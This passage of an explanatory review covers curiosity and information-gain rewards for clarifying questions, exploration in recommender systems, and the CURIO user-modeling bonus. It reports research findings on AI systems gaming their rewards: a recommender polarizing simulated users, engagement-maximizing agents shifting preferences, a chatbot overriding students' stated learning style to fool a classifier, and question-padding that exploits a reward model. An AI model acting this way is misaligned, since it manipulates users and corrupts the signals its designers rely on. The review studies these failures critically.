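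Two variations of the training failed. A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking more, and its win rate fell from round to round. Andukuri and colleagues fixed this by also training the model on its own answers at the end of the selected conversations. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model invented facts about users that they had never mentioned, and it did no better than the original model.

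The score depends on the answer, so it is closer to the value of information than a bonus for learning about the user is. Learning a trait that doesn't change the ideal answer doesn't raise the score. But the ideal answers include unnecessary personal details. One invented user, an astrophysicist named Zara, has been receiving mysterious letters from a stranger, and GPT-4's ideal advice to her on preparing for a job interview compares unexpected questions to those letters. A model that got Zara to mention the letters would raise its score, although the advice would be just as good without them.

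In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) removed facts one at a time from profiles of people's taste in films, then trained a model to ask questions that would restore them, starting with general ones about genre. With simulated users, the trained model rebuilt the profiles more fully. The goal is a complete profile, whether or not the last few facts would change any recommendation.

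### Calculating the best question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, returned to calculating information gain, this time for questions in ordinary language. Their method needs no training and repeats four steps:

1. The language model lists possibilities, such as people the user might be thinking of in a game of 20 Questions, and drops any that conflict with earlier answers.
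2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each question, it estimates how uncertain the answer is now, and how uncertain it would be on average if the model knew which possibility was true. The difference is the expected information gain.
4. It asks the question with the largest gain.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the third step with a player who has already learned that the mystery person is a man born in the 20th century:

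| Question | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty if the person were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal is like the one comparing 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The model couldn't predict the answer even if it knew who the person was.

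BED-LLM raised the success rate at 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with just telling the model to ask good questions, and it didn't lower the rate in any set-up. It also improved film recommendations in tests where language models played the users. Information gain suits 20 Questions especially well because the only goal is to identify the person. With films, some of what the model learns may not affect what it recommends.

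The first step is essential because an information-gain reward computed from a faulty belief would partly reward the model's own mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, a leading model when they began, often suggested possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too soon. Both problems got worse as the conversation went on.

### What questions do to the person answering

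These methods judge a question by how much the system learns or how well it then performs. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how clarifying questions affect the user. In an experiment with 180 people and six everyday decisions, some participants used an assistant that asked clarifying questions before answering, and others used one that didn't. The researchers made some answers break a requirement the user had stated.

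Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to let a fault through if it concerned the part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Being asked about that part apparently reassured them that the assistant had dealt with it.

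This complicates using satisfaction as a task reward. A chatbot that trains on users' ratings could get more reward by asking questions even when its answers are no better, and its users would be less likely to notice.

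## Recommender systems that explore what users like

Recommender systems, such as the one that fills a video app's home page, estimate what users like from what they click, watch and skip, and rarely from direct questions. Companies have tested exploration in these systems on their own platforms, so much of the evidence comes from real users, but the companies chose what to measure.

### Why a recommender stops learning about a person

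Suppose a recommender estimates that a user has a 50% chance of enjoying a cooking video and a 20% chance of enjoying an astronomy video, but the true figures are 40% and 70%. If it always shows the type of video with the highest estimate, the user gets cooking videos, and their reactions gradually bring that estimate down to 40%. Astronomy videos never appear, so their estimate stays at 20%. Always choosing the highest estimate can therefore leave an underestimate in place indefinitely, even though it corrects overestimates.

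*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a closed feedback loop in recommender systems. Users can react only to what the system shows them, and the system trains on those reactions, so its recommendations become narrower. Occasionally showing a video on a new topic, such as astronomy, would break the loop, but users who dislike astronomy would get a worse recommendation. The paper notes that ordinary tests of exploration often show no change in engagement, or even a drop.

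### A larger reward for new interests

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, added a curiosity bonus to a recommender on a commercial platform with billions of users. A neural network condenses the user's history into a list of numbers, u. Each of the 10 million items available has its own list, v. The better the two lists match, the more likely the recommender is to choose the item:

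P(item) = e^(u·v) / (sum of e^(u·v) over all items)

The recommender trains with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on records of past recommendations. Because an older policy made those recommendations, training gives extra weight to the ones the new policy would make more often.

The bonus multiplies the reward when the user enjoys something on a new topic:

reward = c × task reward, if the item reveals a new interest
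reward = task reward, if it does not

Chen and colleagues sorted the items into 10,000 topics, based on which items people tended to choose one after another. In the live test, c was 4, and a topic counted as new if the user had not engaged with it in the past seven days.

A bonus added to the task reward would reward the recommender for showing any unfamiliar item, including one the user ignored. Multiplying the task reward avoids this, because an ignored item's reward of zero stays zero. The bonus for language models that solve maths problems had a similar safeguard, since only correct answers could receive it. But learning that a user dislikes an item can also be informative, and the recommender gets no bonus for that, so the bonus rewards successful discoveries rather than information gain.

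The bonus can also change which recommendation is best. Leaving aside later rewards, an item on a new topic with a 15% chance of success is worth 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, as much as a familiar one with a 60% chance. In the training data, 19% of recorded choices qualified for the bonus with the seven-day window, but only 12% would have with a one-year window, so more than a third of the supposedly new interests were topics the user had already engaged with during the past year.

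### Variety alone did not help

Chen and colleagues compared the bonus with entropy regularization, which rewards the recommender for spreading its choices more evenly:

objective = expected task reward + α × entropy of the policy

This produces variety whether or not the user likes the results. They also tried flagging items in the user's history that revealed a new interest, so that the network could give those items more weight.

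They first evaluated each version on recorded histories kept out of training. Accuracy measures how well the recommendations matched what the user went on to choose. Diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that belong to different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommendations that were on a new topic and that the user liked.

| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity |
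|---|---|---|---|
| No added exploration | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy, α = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 |
| Entropy, α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Entropy, α = 10 | 0.033 | 0.909 | 0.021 |
| Bonus for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Bonus and flag | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

The team then ran A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a system. Entropy regularization did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of user enjoyment, and the results were slightly worse with α = 0.5 than with 0.1. The bonus for new interests significantly improved that measure in a six-week test, and adding the flag improved it further in a two-week test. Both changes also led users to return on more days. With the flag, more casual users (those active on one to four days in two weeks) became highly active.

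Chen and colleagues conclude that serendipity improves the long-term experience, and the comparison partly supports them. Entropy regularization with α = 0.5 produced as much topic diversity as the bonus, so diversity can't explain the difference between the two methods. Accuracy can't fully explain the result either, since the bonus did better than the more accurate original system. But enjoyment did not change when the researchers rewarded the discovery of new content providers instead of new topics, so the kind of serendipity also mattered.

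### What the system learns from exploring

Exploration can also benefit other users, because if a few viewers' reactions show that an obscure video is good, the system can recommend it to many more people. An ordinary A/B test misses this benefit because both groups draw on the same videos, so one group's discoveries reach the other. Su and colleagues therefore divided up the videos as well as the users, so that 5% of users explored 5% of the videos.

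One group's system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these places and had to compete with the rest. In that group, 119% more videos received over 100 further positive reactions within a week. About 50% more passed each higher threshold, from 10,000 to 10 million, within three months.

Su and colleagues hid a random share of the videos from each user for four weeks to test whether a larger selection matters to users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time and was larger when more videos were hidden. However, hiding videos at random removes popular ones as well as obscure ones, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the benefit of discovering obscure videos.

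Another experiment came closer to measuring the value of information. Su and colleagues trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from a system that did not. They used both models to make recommendations without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the first model's recommendations, and the difference grew over three months. Since neither model was exploring, the benefit must have come from what the first model had learned.

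The team also tested a way of exploring based on the system's uncertainty. Normally the system ranks videos by the estimated chance that the user will finish them. The new version ranks each video by a random draw from a bell curve centered on that estimate, and the curve is wider when the estimate is less certain. For example, a video with an estimate of 0.50 ± 0.10 ranks above one at 0.60 ± 0.01 about 16% of the time.

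In a six-week A/B test, this increased the number of satisfied daily users, and the number of topics that users reacted to positively rose by 1.25%. The system was more uncertain about new and unpopular videos, but its uncertainty barely correlated with how active the user was (0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1). It was therefore exploring mainly to learn about videos rather than little-known users.

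### Language models that suggest new interests

A recommender that learns only from past behaviour has little basis for guessing which unfamiliar topic a user might like. Language models can draw on general knowledge instead. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on a short-video platform in which one language model proposes new topics and another predicts how much users will like them.

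The team first tried to train the proposing model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model learned to keep suggesting words with high rewards, such as "cat" and "toys", and after 5,000 steps only 2% of its suggestions were in the correct format. Splitting the job between two models avoided this. In live tests, people watched more of what the system recommended and engaged with more topics than they had with the proposing model alone.

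Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, had a language model summarize each user's interests and suggest three related but new ones for each. In a live test lasting more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04%, and so did the number of topics people engaged with. For someone who watches an hour of video a day, 0.04% is about a second and a half a day. Such a small effect can matter to a company with billions of users, but it is weak evidence about whether any one of them is better off.

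The system showed videos on the suggested new topics 41% less often than videos on known interests. When it did show them, people were 13.6% more likely to watch. This may be because the platform had been neglecting topics people would enjoy, or because a separate ranking system, which selected the videos to show, let through only the most promising unfamiliar ones.

Most of the live test's gain in satisfied watch time came from casual users, about whom the platform knows least. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) suggests the opposite pattern, though its evidence is weaker. It used a language model to stand in for users and choose between recommendations with and without exploration. The model chose recommendations without exploration in 52–62% of cases for users with ten past interactions, but chose those with exploration in 61–73% of cases for users with fifty. The results may not conflict,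 because the live test introduced the summaries of known interests at the same time as the new topics, and casual users may have benefited mainly from the summaries.

### Time spent and what users value

Most of these live results measure how much people use a platform. They don't distinguish between someone who returns more often because the recommendations have improved and someone who does so because the app has become harder to stop using. The number of satisfied daily users in Su and colleagues' tests is a better measure, but it relies on a model to predict how people would answer a satisfaction survey.

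Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models the gap between what people spend time on and what they value. In the model, users decide deliberately whether to start something, but impulse determines how long they continue. One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. With invented numbers:

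| | Calm music | Favourite singer |
|---|---|---|
| Average listening time | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Value to the user while working | 10 | 8 |

A recommender that maximizes listening time plays the singer. The user can discourage this by refusing the singer's songs, but each refusal means giving up something they would have enjoyed. In the hardest case, other people's behaviour keeps the recommender favouring the singer unless this user refuses outright. Refusing then costs the user 8 now and gains them 2 at each later step, when they hear calm music instead. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only if the user looks ahead more than

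value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

steps, which is 10/2 = 5 in this example. Less patient users accept the singer, and the recommender has no reason to change. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the user would have to look 10 steps ahead. The closer the tempting option comes to what the user really wants, the harder it is to justify refusing it.

A button for signalling disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. If that effort lowers the user's utility by 1, the threshold in the example falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users know what they value.

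The bonus for new interests doesn't correct this problem. If the task reward overvalues tempting videos, multiplying it by four for new topics trains the recommender to look for tempting videos on those topics.

### Making users easier to predict

A recommender can also increase engagement by changing what people like, which Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Recommendations can influence users' opinions, which affect what they click later. An agent that maximizes long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to use this influence whenever doing so increases its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans define an agent as exploiting user tampering if its policy ever makes different recommendations from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

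Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea with simulated users who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each article from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on research into polarization on social media.

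The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked, then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Suppose eight opposing articles raise a user's chance of clicking their own side's articles from 40% to 70%. Showing the opposing articles loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks, but the next 15 articles from the user's own side gain 15 × 0.3 = 4.5. The recommender mostly gave centrists what they already liked, since it could not polarize them.

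To use this strategy, the recommender had to learn which side a user was on before it could polarize them. This information helped the recommender earn reward but did not benefit the user. The recommender barely needed the strategy, because a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending ten articles at random and then recommending only from the most successful source. Even so, repeated training runs kept arriving at the polarizing strategy.

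*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies a less specific form of influence. Its simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices less random for some preferences than for others. Predictable users are easier to keep engaged because they more reliably choose what they like best.

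Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximizes immediate engagement, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. They scored each item a user chose against three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at that moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
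|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning increased engagement 31% by pushing users towards one set of preferences. Judged by their initial preferences, though, what users chose was worth almost nothing. The version in the last row was trained on all three scores together, so it was penalized for changing users' preferences. Its engagement was somewhat lower, but it did much better on the other two measures.

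A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The penalized recommenders still scored well above the others when judged by the inferred preferences, although the gap was smaller than when judged by the users' actual preferences.

Both simulations show what can happen, but not how often it does. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues designed their environment so that changing users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward. Neither recommender had a curiosity bonus, so a reward for long-term engagement was enough to cause the problem. A bonus for becoming more certain about the user could make it worse, because the recommender can become more certain by making the user more predictable.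 CURIO's experiments include a chatbot that steers simulated users toward one type.

### Does variety protect users?

Defenders of exploration can argue that it broadens people's preferences rather than narrowing them. In Chen and colleagues' six-week test, users whose recommender had the bonus engaged with more topics each week than other users and divided their attention among them more evenly, and the difference grew over time. Both measures should have fallen if the recommender had been pushing everyone towards a few predictable interests. The bonus also rewards the recommender for continuing to explore beyond a user's known interests.

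This is good evidence against one kind of harm, but a recommender can show people varied content and still manipulate them. The polarizing recommender polarized people by showing them more opposing views than they would have chosen for themselves. Counting topics also doesn't measure whether someone's opinions within a topic have become more extreme.

Comparing people's choices with their initial preferences has the opposite weakness. Someone who happily discovers astronomy would score badly on that measure, just like someone the recommender had manipulated. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender shouldn't try to keep people's preferences fixed. A platform could learn more by asking users some weeks later whether they welcome the change in what they watch, but no report of the live tests mentions this.

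## CURIO: a chatbot rewarded for working out who the user is

A chatbot that earns a bonus for being certain about its user can find out what the user wants, or it can take a shortcut like the polarizing recommender's and steer the conversation until the user appears to fit a type it already knows. In tests with simulated users, Wan and colleagues saw both outcomes across six bonuses for learning about the user. They call their method CURIO, short for Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective. The chatbot adapted better to each user with the best bonus, but it overrode the preference of one whole group with the worst.

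Wan and colleagues first posted the paper in April 2025, revised it in July, and published it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year. The detailed figures below come from the July revision, which the project page also follows. They make the same broad claims in the NeurIPS abstract: better personalization, better results with unfamiliar users, and no loss of conversation quality. In the July figures, whether conversation quality drops depends heavily on which bonus the designer picks.

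### Four language models in one training loop

CURIO treats the user's type as a hidden state that stays the same throughout the conversation. Four language models take part in training:

- The policy model is the chatbot that is learning.
- The environment model plays the user, following a profile that the chatbot can't see.
- The reward model scores the whole conversation once it is over, which gives the task reward.
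- The user model reads the conversation after each of the user's replies and gives a probability for every possible type.

Only the first of these four models changes during training. All four were small versions of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The user model had 7 billion parameters, and the other three had 2 billion each.

For example, the chatbot might ask a simulated student how they like to learn. The student answers, the user model updates its belief, and the chatbot receives a bonus that depends on the old and new beliefs. Wan and colleagues multiply the bonus by a weight λ of 9 before adding it to the task reward.

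The user model is a frozen classifier, so the chatbot can't change it. But the chatbot writes about half of the classifier's input, so it can influence the classifier's prediction even if the user reveals nothing.

The other three models are needed only for training. Afterwards, the chatbot talks to users without computing a bonus, using whatever it has learned about asking questions and adapting.

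### Six bonuses

Let b be the user model's belief before a turn, b′ its belief after the turn, u* the user's true type, and |U| the number of types. Leaving out discounting, the six bonuses are:

| Bonus | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | b′(u*) − b(u*) |
| Log-accuracy gain | log b′(u*) − log b(u*) |
| Certainty gain | H(b) − H(b′) |
| Accuracy level | b′(u*) − 1/\|U\| |
| Certainty level | log \|U\| − H(b′) |
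| Size of the belief change | KL(b′ ‖ b) |

The first three bonuses reward the change in a score, as potential-based shaping requires. The accuracy level and certainty level bonuses reward the score itself at every turn. The last bonus is the information gain that VIME uses for its world model. It rewards a change in belief in any direction, so the chatbot receives it twice when a belief shifts away and then back.

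Three of the formulas contain the user's real type, u*, so the designer must know it to compute them. The other three use only the user model's probabilities.

These differences show up in an example where the student prefers stories to hands-on activities. The user model starts by giving the story type and the hands-on type a probability of 50% each. In the first conversation, the chatbot asks what the student prefers, the student says stories, and the probability of the story type rises to 95%. In the second, the chatbot keeps proposing activities until that probability falls to 5%. The last column adds a turn to the first conversation that reveals nothing new about the student. Logarithms are to base 2.

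| Bonus | Chatbot asks, belief in "stories" rises to 95% | Chatbot pushes activities, belief in "stories" falls to 5% | One more turn at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Log-accuracy gain | 0.93 | −3.32 | 0 |
| Certainty gain | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Accuracy level | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Certainty level | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Size of the belief change | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

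The bonuses that don't depend on the truth are as large for a confident mistake as for a correct answer. The two level bonuses reward turns that achieve nothing.

Log-accuracy gain and certainty gain are more closely related than the table suggests. Suppose the user model is well calibrated, so that when it gives a type 95%, that type is correct 95% of the time. The average log-accuracy gain in moving from 50/50 to 95/5 is then

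0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322 ≈ 0.71 bits

which equals the certainty gain. The two come apart only when the user model's confidence is out of line with the facts. A designer who trusts the user model completely could use either, but reinforcement learning tends to find the conversations in which that trust is misplaced.

### Exercise advice

In the first setting, the chatbot acts as a health adviser. It talks with a simulated user for several turns and then recommends an exercise strategy. Each user has a profile of 20 attributes, five of which determine the right strategy. The task reward depends on whether the chatbot recommends that strategy.

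| Training | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example conversations only | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning with the task reward only | 68.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the accuracy-gain bonus | 87.5% |

The bonus cut the share of wrong recommendations from 31.5% to 12.5%. A recommendation is correct if it matches the strategy that the user's profile calls for, so this result doesn't depend on how a language model rates conversations.

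Much of the difference was with users who had not appeared in training. Wan and colleagues found that the chatbot without the bonus did noticeably worse with these users than with those it had trained on. They suggest that it had memorized links between superficial details and strategies. For example, if most of the training users who mentioned a dog happened to need a walking plan, a chatbot could earn reward by recommending walks to dog owners without ever asking about their health. The bonus rewards the chatbot for asking questions that distinguish one type of user from another, which also helps with new users. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis.

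The setting also suits a curiosity bonus unusually well. If the types in the user model correspond to the strategies, the chatbot gets no bonus for learning any of the 15 irrelevant attributes unless it gives evidence about a relevant one, so the chatbot has little reason to ask, for example, where the user grew up. The researchers could arrange this because they wrote the rule connecting profiles to strategies.

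### Teaching two kinds of student

The second setting is closer to ordinary conversation, where adapting to the user is only part of doing the job well. The chatbot plays the teacher in a collection of simulated lessons, explaining a topic to a student. Some students prefer stories and others prefer hands-on activities.

There is no correct answer to check in a lesson, so Wan and colleagues had Gemini, Google's large language model, compare pairs of conversations. It judged which of the two better suited the student's true preference, and separately which was the better conversation overall. The baseline was a chatbot trained on the task reward alone. These are the shares of comparisons that each CURIO chatbot won against it:

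| Bonus | Personalization | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Log-accuracy gain | 74% | 57.5% |

The accuracy-gain chatbot adapted to students better than the baseline but lost about six in ten comparisons with it on quality. The log-accuracy version beat the baseline on both. It scored about one percentage point lower than the accuracy-gain version on personalization but 17 points higher on quality, so learning about the student doesn't necessarily make conversations worse.

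It is less clear why the logarithm helped. It may have helped by rewarding early progress in identifying the user more than later confirmation. Accuracy gain gives a bonus of 0.1 for raising the probability of the true type from 0.1 to 0.2, and the same for raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Log-accuracy gain gives 1 bit for the first step and 0.17 bits for the second, so once the user model is roughly right, the chatbot has little more to gain by confirming it and can focus on the lesson. The large penalty for a confident mistake may also have discouraged pushing students towards the wrong style. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

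All the accuracy-based bonuses improved personalization significantly, including the one that rewarded the level of accuracy rather than a gain in it. Bonuses for gains generally harmed conversation quality less than the others did. Wan and colleagues describe conversation quality as significantly higher than the baseline's only for the bonus based on log-accuracy gain.

The baseline was also a weak comparison for personalization, because it had stopped distinguishing between the two types of student. The reward model scored lessons without taking the student's preferred style into account, and the baseline chatbot exploited this by settling on a mixed style it called "role-playing video", which matched neither type of student but earned a high score. The bonus corrected this failure of ordinary training, but a reward model that accounted for each student's preferences might have corrected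 it too.

A language model's judgment also doesn't measure whether anyone learned the topic. Gemini could detect that a lesson contained the stories a student wanted, but no student took a test afterwards, and a simulated student's score would have meant little.

### Longer conversations

Two of the failures follow directly from the formulas. The first is that rewarding accuracy at every turn made conversations longer. At a weight of 9, the chatbot gets about 4 points for every extra turn when the user model assigns 95% probability to the right type. The delay doesn't matter to a simulated student, but it would bother a person with a quick question.

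### Controlling behaviour

The second failure came from rewarding certainty about the user. The chatbot with this kind of bonus learned to treat everyone as a hands-on learner. Against the baseline, it won 96% of the personalization comparisons for hands-on learners and 0.5% of those for students who liked stories.

The bonus produced excellent lessons for one group by sacrificing the other's. If the two groups are the same size, these results average 48%, which looks like a tie, so someone who checked only the overall figure would conclude that the bonus had made little difference.

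Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and illustrate it with a sample lesson. The student says they would like to learn through storytelling, but the chatbot, acting as the teacher, keeps directing the lesson back to hands-on activities. A lesson full of activities resembles a lesson with a hands-on learner, so the classifier assigns a high probability to that learning style and the chatbot receives its bonus.

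A user model that updated its probabilities correctly could not be misled this way. It would account for the fact that the teacher had chosen the activities, and would give more weight to what the student had said. Averaged over many lessons, its final probability for "hands-on" would equal the actual share of hands-on learners, so if half the students prefer stories, no style of teaching could make it confident that nearly all of them are hands-on. The bonus therefore rewarded the chatbot for finding a flaw in the classifier.

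The simulated students made the flaw easier to exploit because they tended to agree with whatever the teacher proposed. Students who objected each time would have given the classifier more evidence of their true type. The bonus doesn't favour hands-on work over stories, so which group lost out probably depended on which style the teacher could more easily push the classifier or the students towards.

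In these experiments the student's true type never changed, so the chatbot misled the classifier without altering anyone's tastes. In the recommender simulations of Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, preferences did shift. With a real user, both could happen. A learner who is given only activities may come to accept them, and the user model would then be correct only because the chatbot had changed the learner.

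Rewarding certainty did not cause the same trouble in the exercise setting, where the certainty-gain bonus led to about 84% correct recommendations, almost as many as accuracy gain. This may be because the user's profile there contains definite facts, such as age. A chatbot can make a student look like a hands-on learner by filling a lesson with activities, but it has a harder time making a user look much younger. The task reward may also help, since a chatbot that settles on the wrong type of user loses reward. It probably matters less, though, because a reward of 1 for the right plan would be a weak restraint against a bonus weight of 9.

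This makes certainty most dangerous for the things people want a personal chatbot to pick up, such as their tastes, moods and ways of learning. The text contains fewer hard facts about them, and the chatbot's own behaviour affects the evidence.

### Does the bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

Wan and colleagues justify the three gain bonuses with Eck and colleagues' version of the potential-based shaping theorem, which was proved for beliefs. Such a bonus doesn't change which policy is best, so they expect it only to make the best policy easier to learn. They acknowledge that the other three bonuses don't have this guarantee.

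Conversations end, however, and the theorem then holds only if the potential drops to zero at the end. For accuracy gain this means taking back whatever probability the user model gives the true type at the last turn. If the chatbot instead keeps its gains, as the formulas suggest, its total bonus is

9 × (final probability of the true type − starting probability)

and depends on how it behaves. Invented figures for two exercise advisers show what this can do. A correct recommendation is worth 1, and both start from the same probability, which therefore doesn't affect the comparison.

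| | Correct recommendations | Final probability of the true type | Task reward + 9 × final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 90% | 0.80 | 8.10 |
| Adviser B | 70% | 0.85 | 8.35 |

Adviser B might spend its last turns getting the user to confirm things that make the user's type obvious to the user model, and then recommend carelessly. B gives worse advice than A but receives more reward at any bonus weight above 4. At a weight of 9, raising the user model's confidence by one percentage point adds as much reward as raising the rate of correct advice by nine percentage points. With the deduction at the end, both advisers would receive the same total bonus, so A would receive more reward at any weight.

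So without that deduction, we can't assume that CURIO's bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem's guarantee would also be of limited use in the teaching experiment, because the reward model there didn't consider which style the student preferred. Under such a reward, the best policy can be one that ignores half the students. A bonus that didn't change the best policy could have helped the chatbot find it faster, but could not have made personalization part of the goal.

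The improvement in personalization must therefore have another cause. Training may have stopped well short of the best policy, and a bonus that arrives every turn can affect where it stops. Or the bonus may have changed the goal by rewarding the chatbot for showing what the student was like. Changing the goal would be a fault under the theorem, but it is arguably what the designer wanted, since the original task reward left out something students care about.

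On this view, the choice between accuracy and certainty matters more than the choice between a gain and a level. Certainty gain, like accuracy gain, has the potential-based form, and with the deduction at the end it would pass the same test. That form limits how much reward a chatbot can earn by repeating itself, but it doesn't ensure that the user model's belief is true.

### The true type is known only for simulated users

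The accuracy-based bonuses avoid controlling behaviour because they compare the user model's belief with the truth, which the designer of a simulation writes into the user's profile. A company that trained its chatbot on live conversations would not know the truth about its customers, so it could compute only the bonuses based on certainty or on the size of the belief change.

The bonus that worked best needs information that is available only for invented people, and the one that would be easy to use with real people produced a teacher that overruled its students.

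One way to avoid needing real users' true types is to train the chatbot entirely on simulated users before releasing it, since the true type is needed only during training. The chatbot's habits would then be only as good as the simulation. Another is to recruit volunteers who state their preferences in a questionnaire that the chatbot can't see. An accuracy bonus could be based on their answers, but only for traits that people can describe accurately, and collecting the answers would take far more time and money than generating another thousand profiles.

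Both approaches still rely on a list of types. A real student may like stories in history and experiments in chemistry, or want a story today because they are tired. With only two types, the user model has to assign that student to one of them, and the accuracy bonus rewards the chatbot for helping it do so.

### Later designs without a list of types

In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) criticize CURIO mainly for its fixed list. They credit it with pioneering personalization during the conversation, but argue that people's preferences are often continuous, vague or changing and don't fit predefined categories. Their own chatbot is rewarded when the user seems willing to keep talking, not for working out who the user is.

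They trained a simulated user on conversations from an online game. The full collection holds 3.4 million conversations between 250,000 players and the game's characters, with an average of 8.4 turns each. The simulated user sees two earlier conversations by the same player, imitates that player's style, and marks each reply to show whether it wants to continue or stop. The chatbot's reward for a message is

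reward = 1 − min(2α × probability that the user stops, 1)

With α = 1, a message that leaves a 10% chance of stopping earns a reward of 0.8. If the chance is 50% or more, the reward is zero and the conversation ends. The value of α rises during training, so the chatbot has to keep improving to earn as much as before. Once α reaches 2, a 10% chance of stopping earns only 0.6.

A question about someone's interests may not please them at once, but may improve the conversation later. CURIO therefore rewards the chatbot as soon as it gets the answer. Peng and colleagues instead simulate several continuations of the conversation after each candidate message, and combine the message's own reward with the average reward at the ends of those continuations. The simulations are longer early in the conversation, when there is most to discover, and shorter towards the end. This method rewards useful questions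 without anyone having to specify what the chatbot should learn about the user.

It also changes what counts as success. A person who asks when a pharmacy closes, gets the answer and leaves would give this chatbot no reward. Players may well enjoy long conversations with game characters. For an assistant, however, conversation length has the same weakness as listening time in Shirali's model, which can favour whatever is hardest to stop over what the user values. Peng and colleagues recognise part of this risk, warning that a chatbot may prolong conversations by repeating pointless questions or pressing the user to stay. They intend the increasingly strict simulated user to counter this.

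*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) learns about users from their next message instead. The system treats an answer as a mild success if the user carries on without correcting it or restating a preference, and as a failure if the user complains or repeats a requirement. When the next message has little to do with the last one, the system gives the signal less weight, because users change the subject for many reasons. It also compares each user's feedback with their own running average, to account for people who complain habitually.

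These signals adjust a numerical profile of the user, which determines which stored preferences the chatbot looks up. The method doesn't need to be given the user's true type or ask the user extra questions. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an answer was good. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions checked the assistant's work less and accepted more of its mistakes, so a system that treated a lack of complaints as approval would have recorded those mistakes as successes.

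A chatbot can also learn to ask questions to earn reward without any curiosity bonus. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chatbot that trained in conversations with a simulated patient, writing up to four replies in each. A reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score was the chatbot's reward. The chatbot learned to put several questions in one message and to present questions as lists of options, because the reward model overvalued both. The same habits had appeared when it trained on single replies, so having it continue the conversation during training did not remove them.

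The remedy in that case was to identify such habits during training and penalize them, which worked in whole conversations as well as for single replies. Adding a bonus like CURIO's to a reward model of this kind would reward questions twice, once because the answers reveal the user's type and once because the reward model scores replies higher simply for containing questions.

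## InfoPO and ΔBelief-RL: rewards for answers that change what the agent believes or does

CURIO needs a list of user types and a separate model to guess which type the chatbot is talking to. Two methods from 2026 need neither, because they compute the bonus from the probabilities of the language model they are training. ΔBelief-RL rewards an agent for questions whose answers raise the probability it gives to the right solution. InfoPO rewards it for questions whose answers change what it does next. Researchers have trained and tested both only with simulated users.

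### Confidence in the right answer

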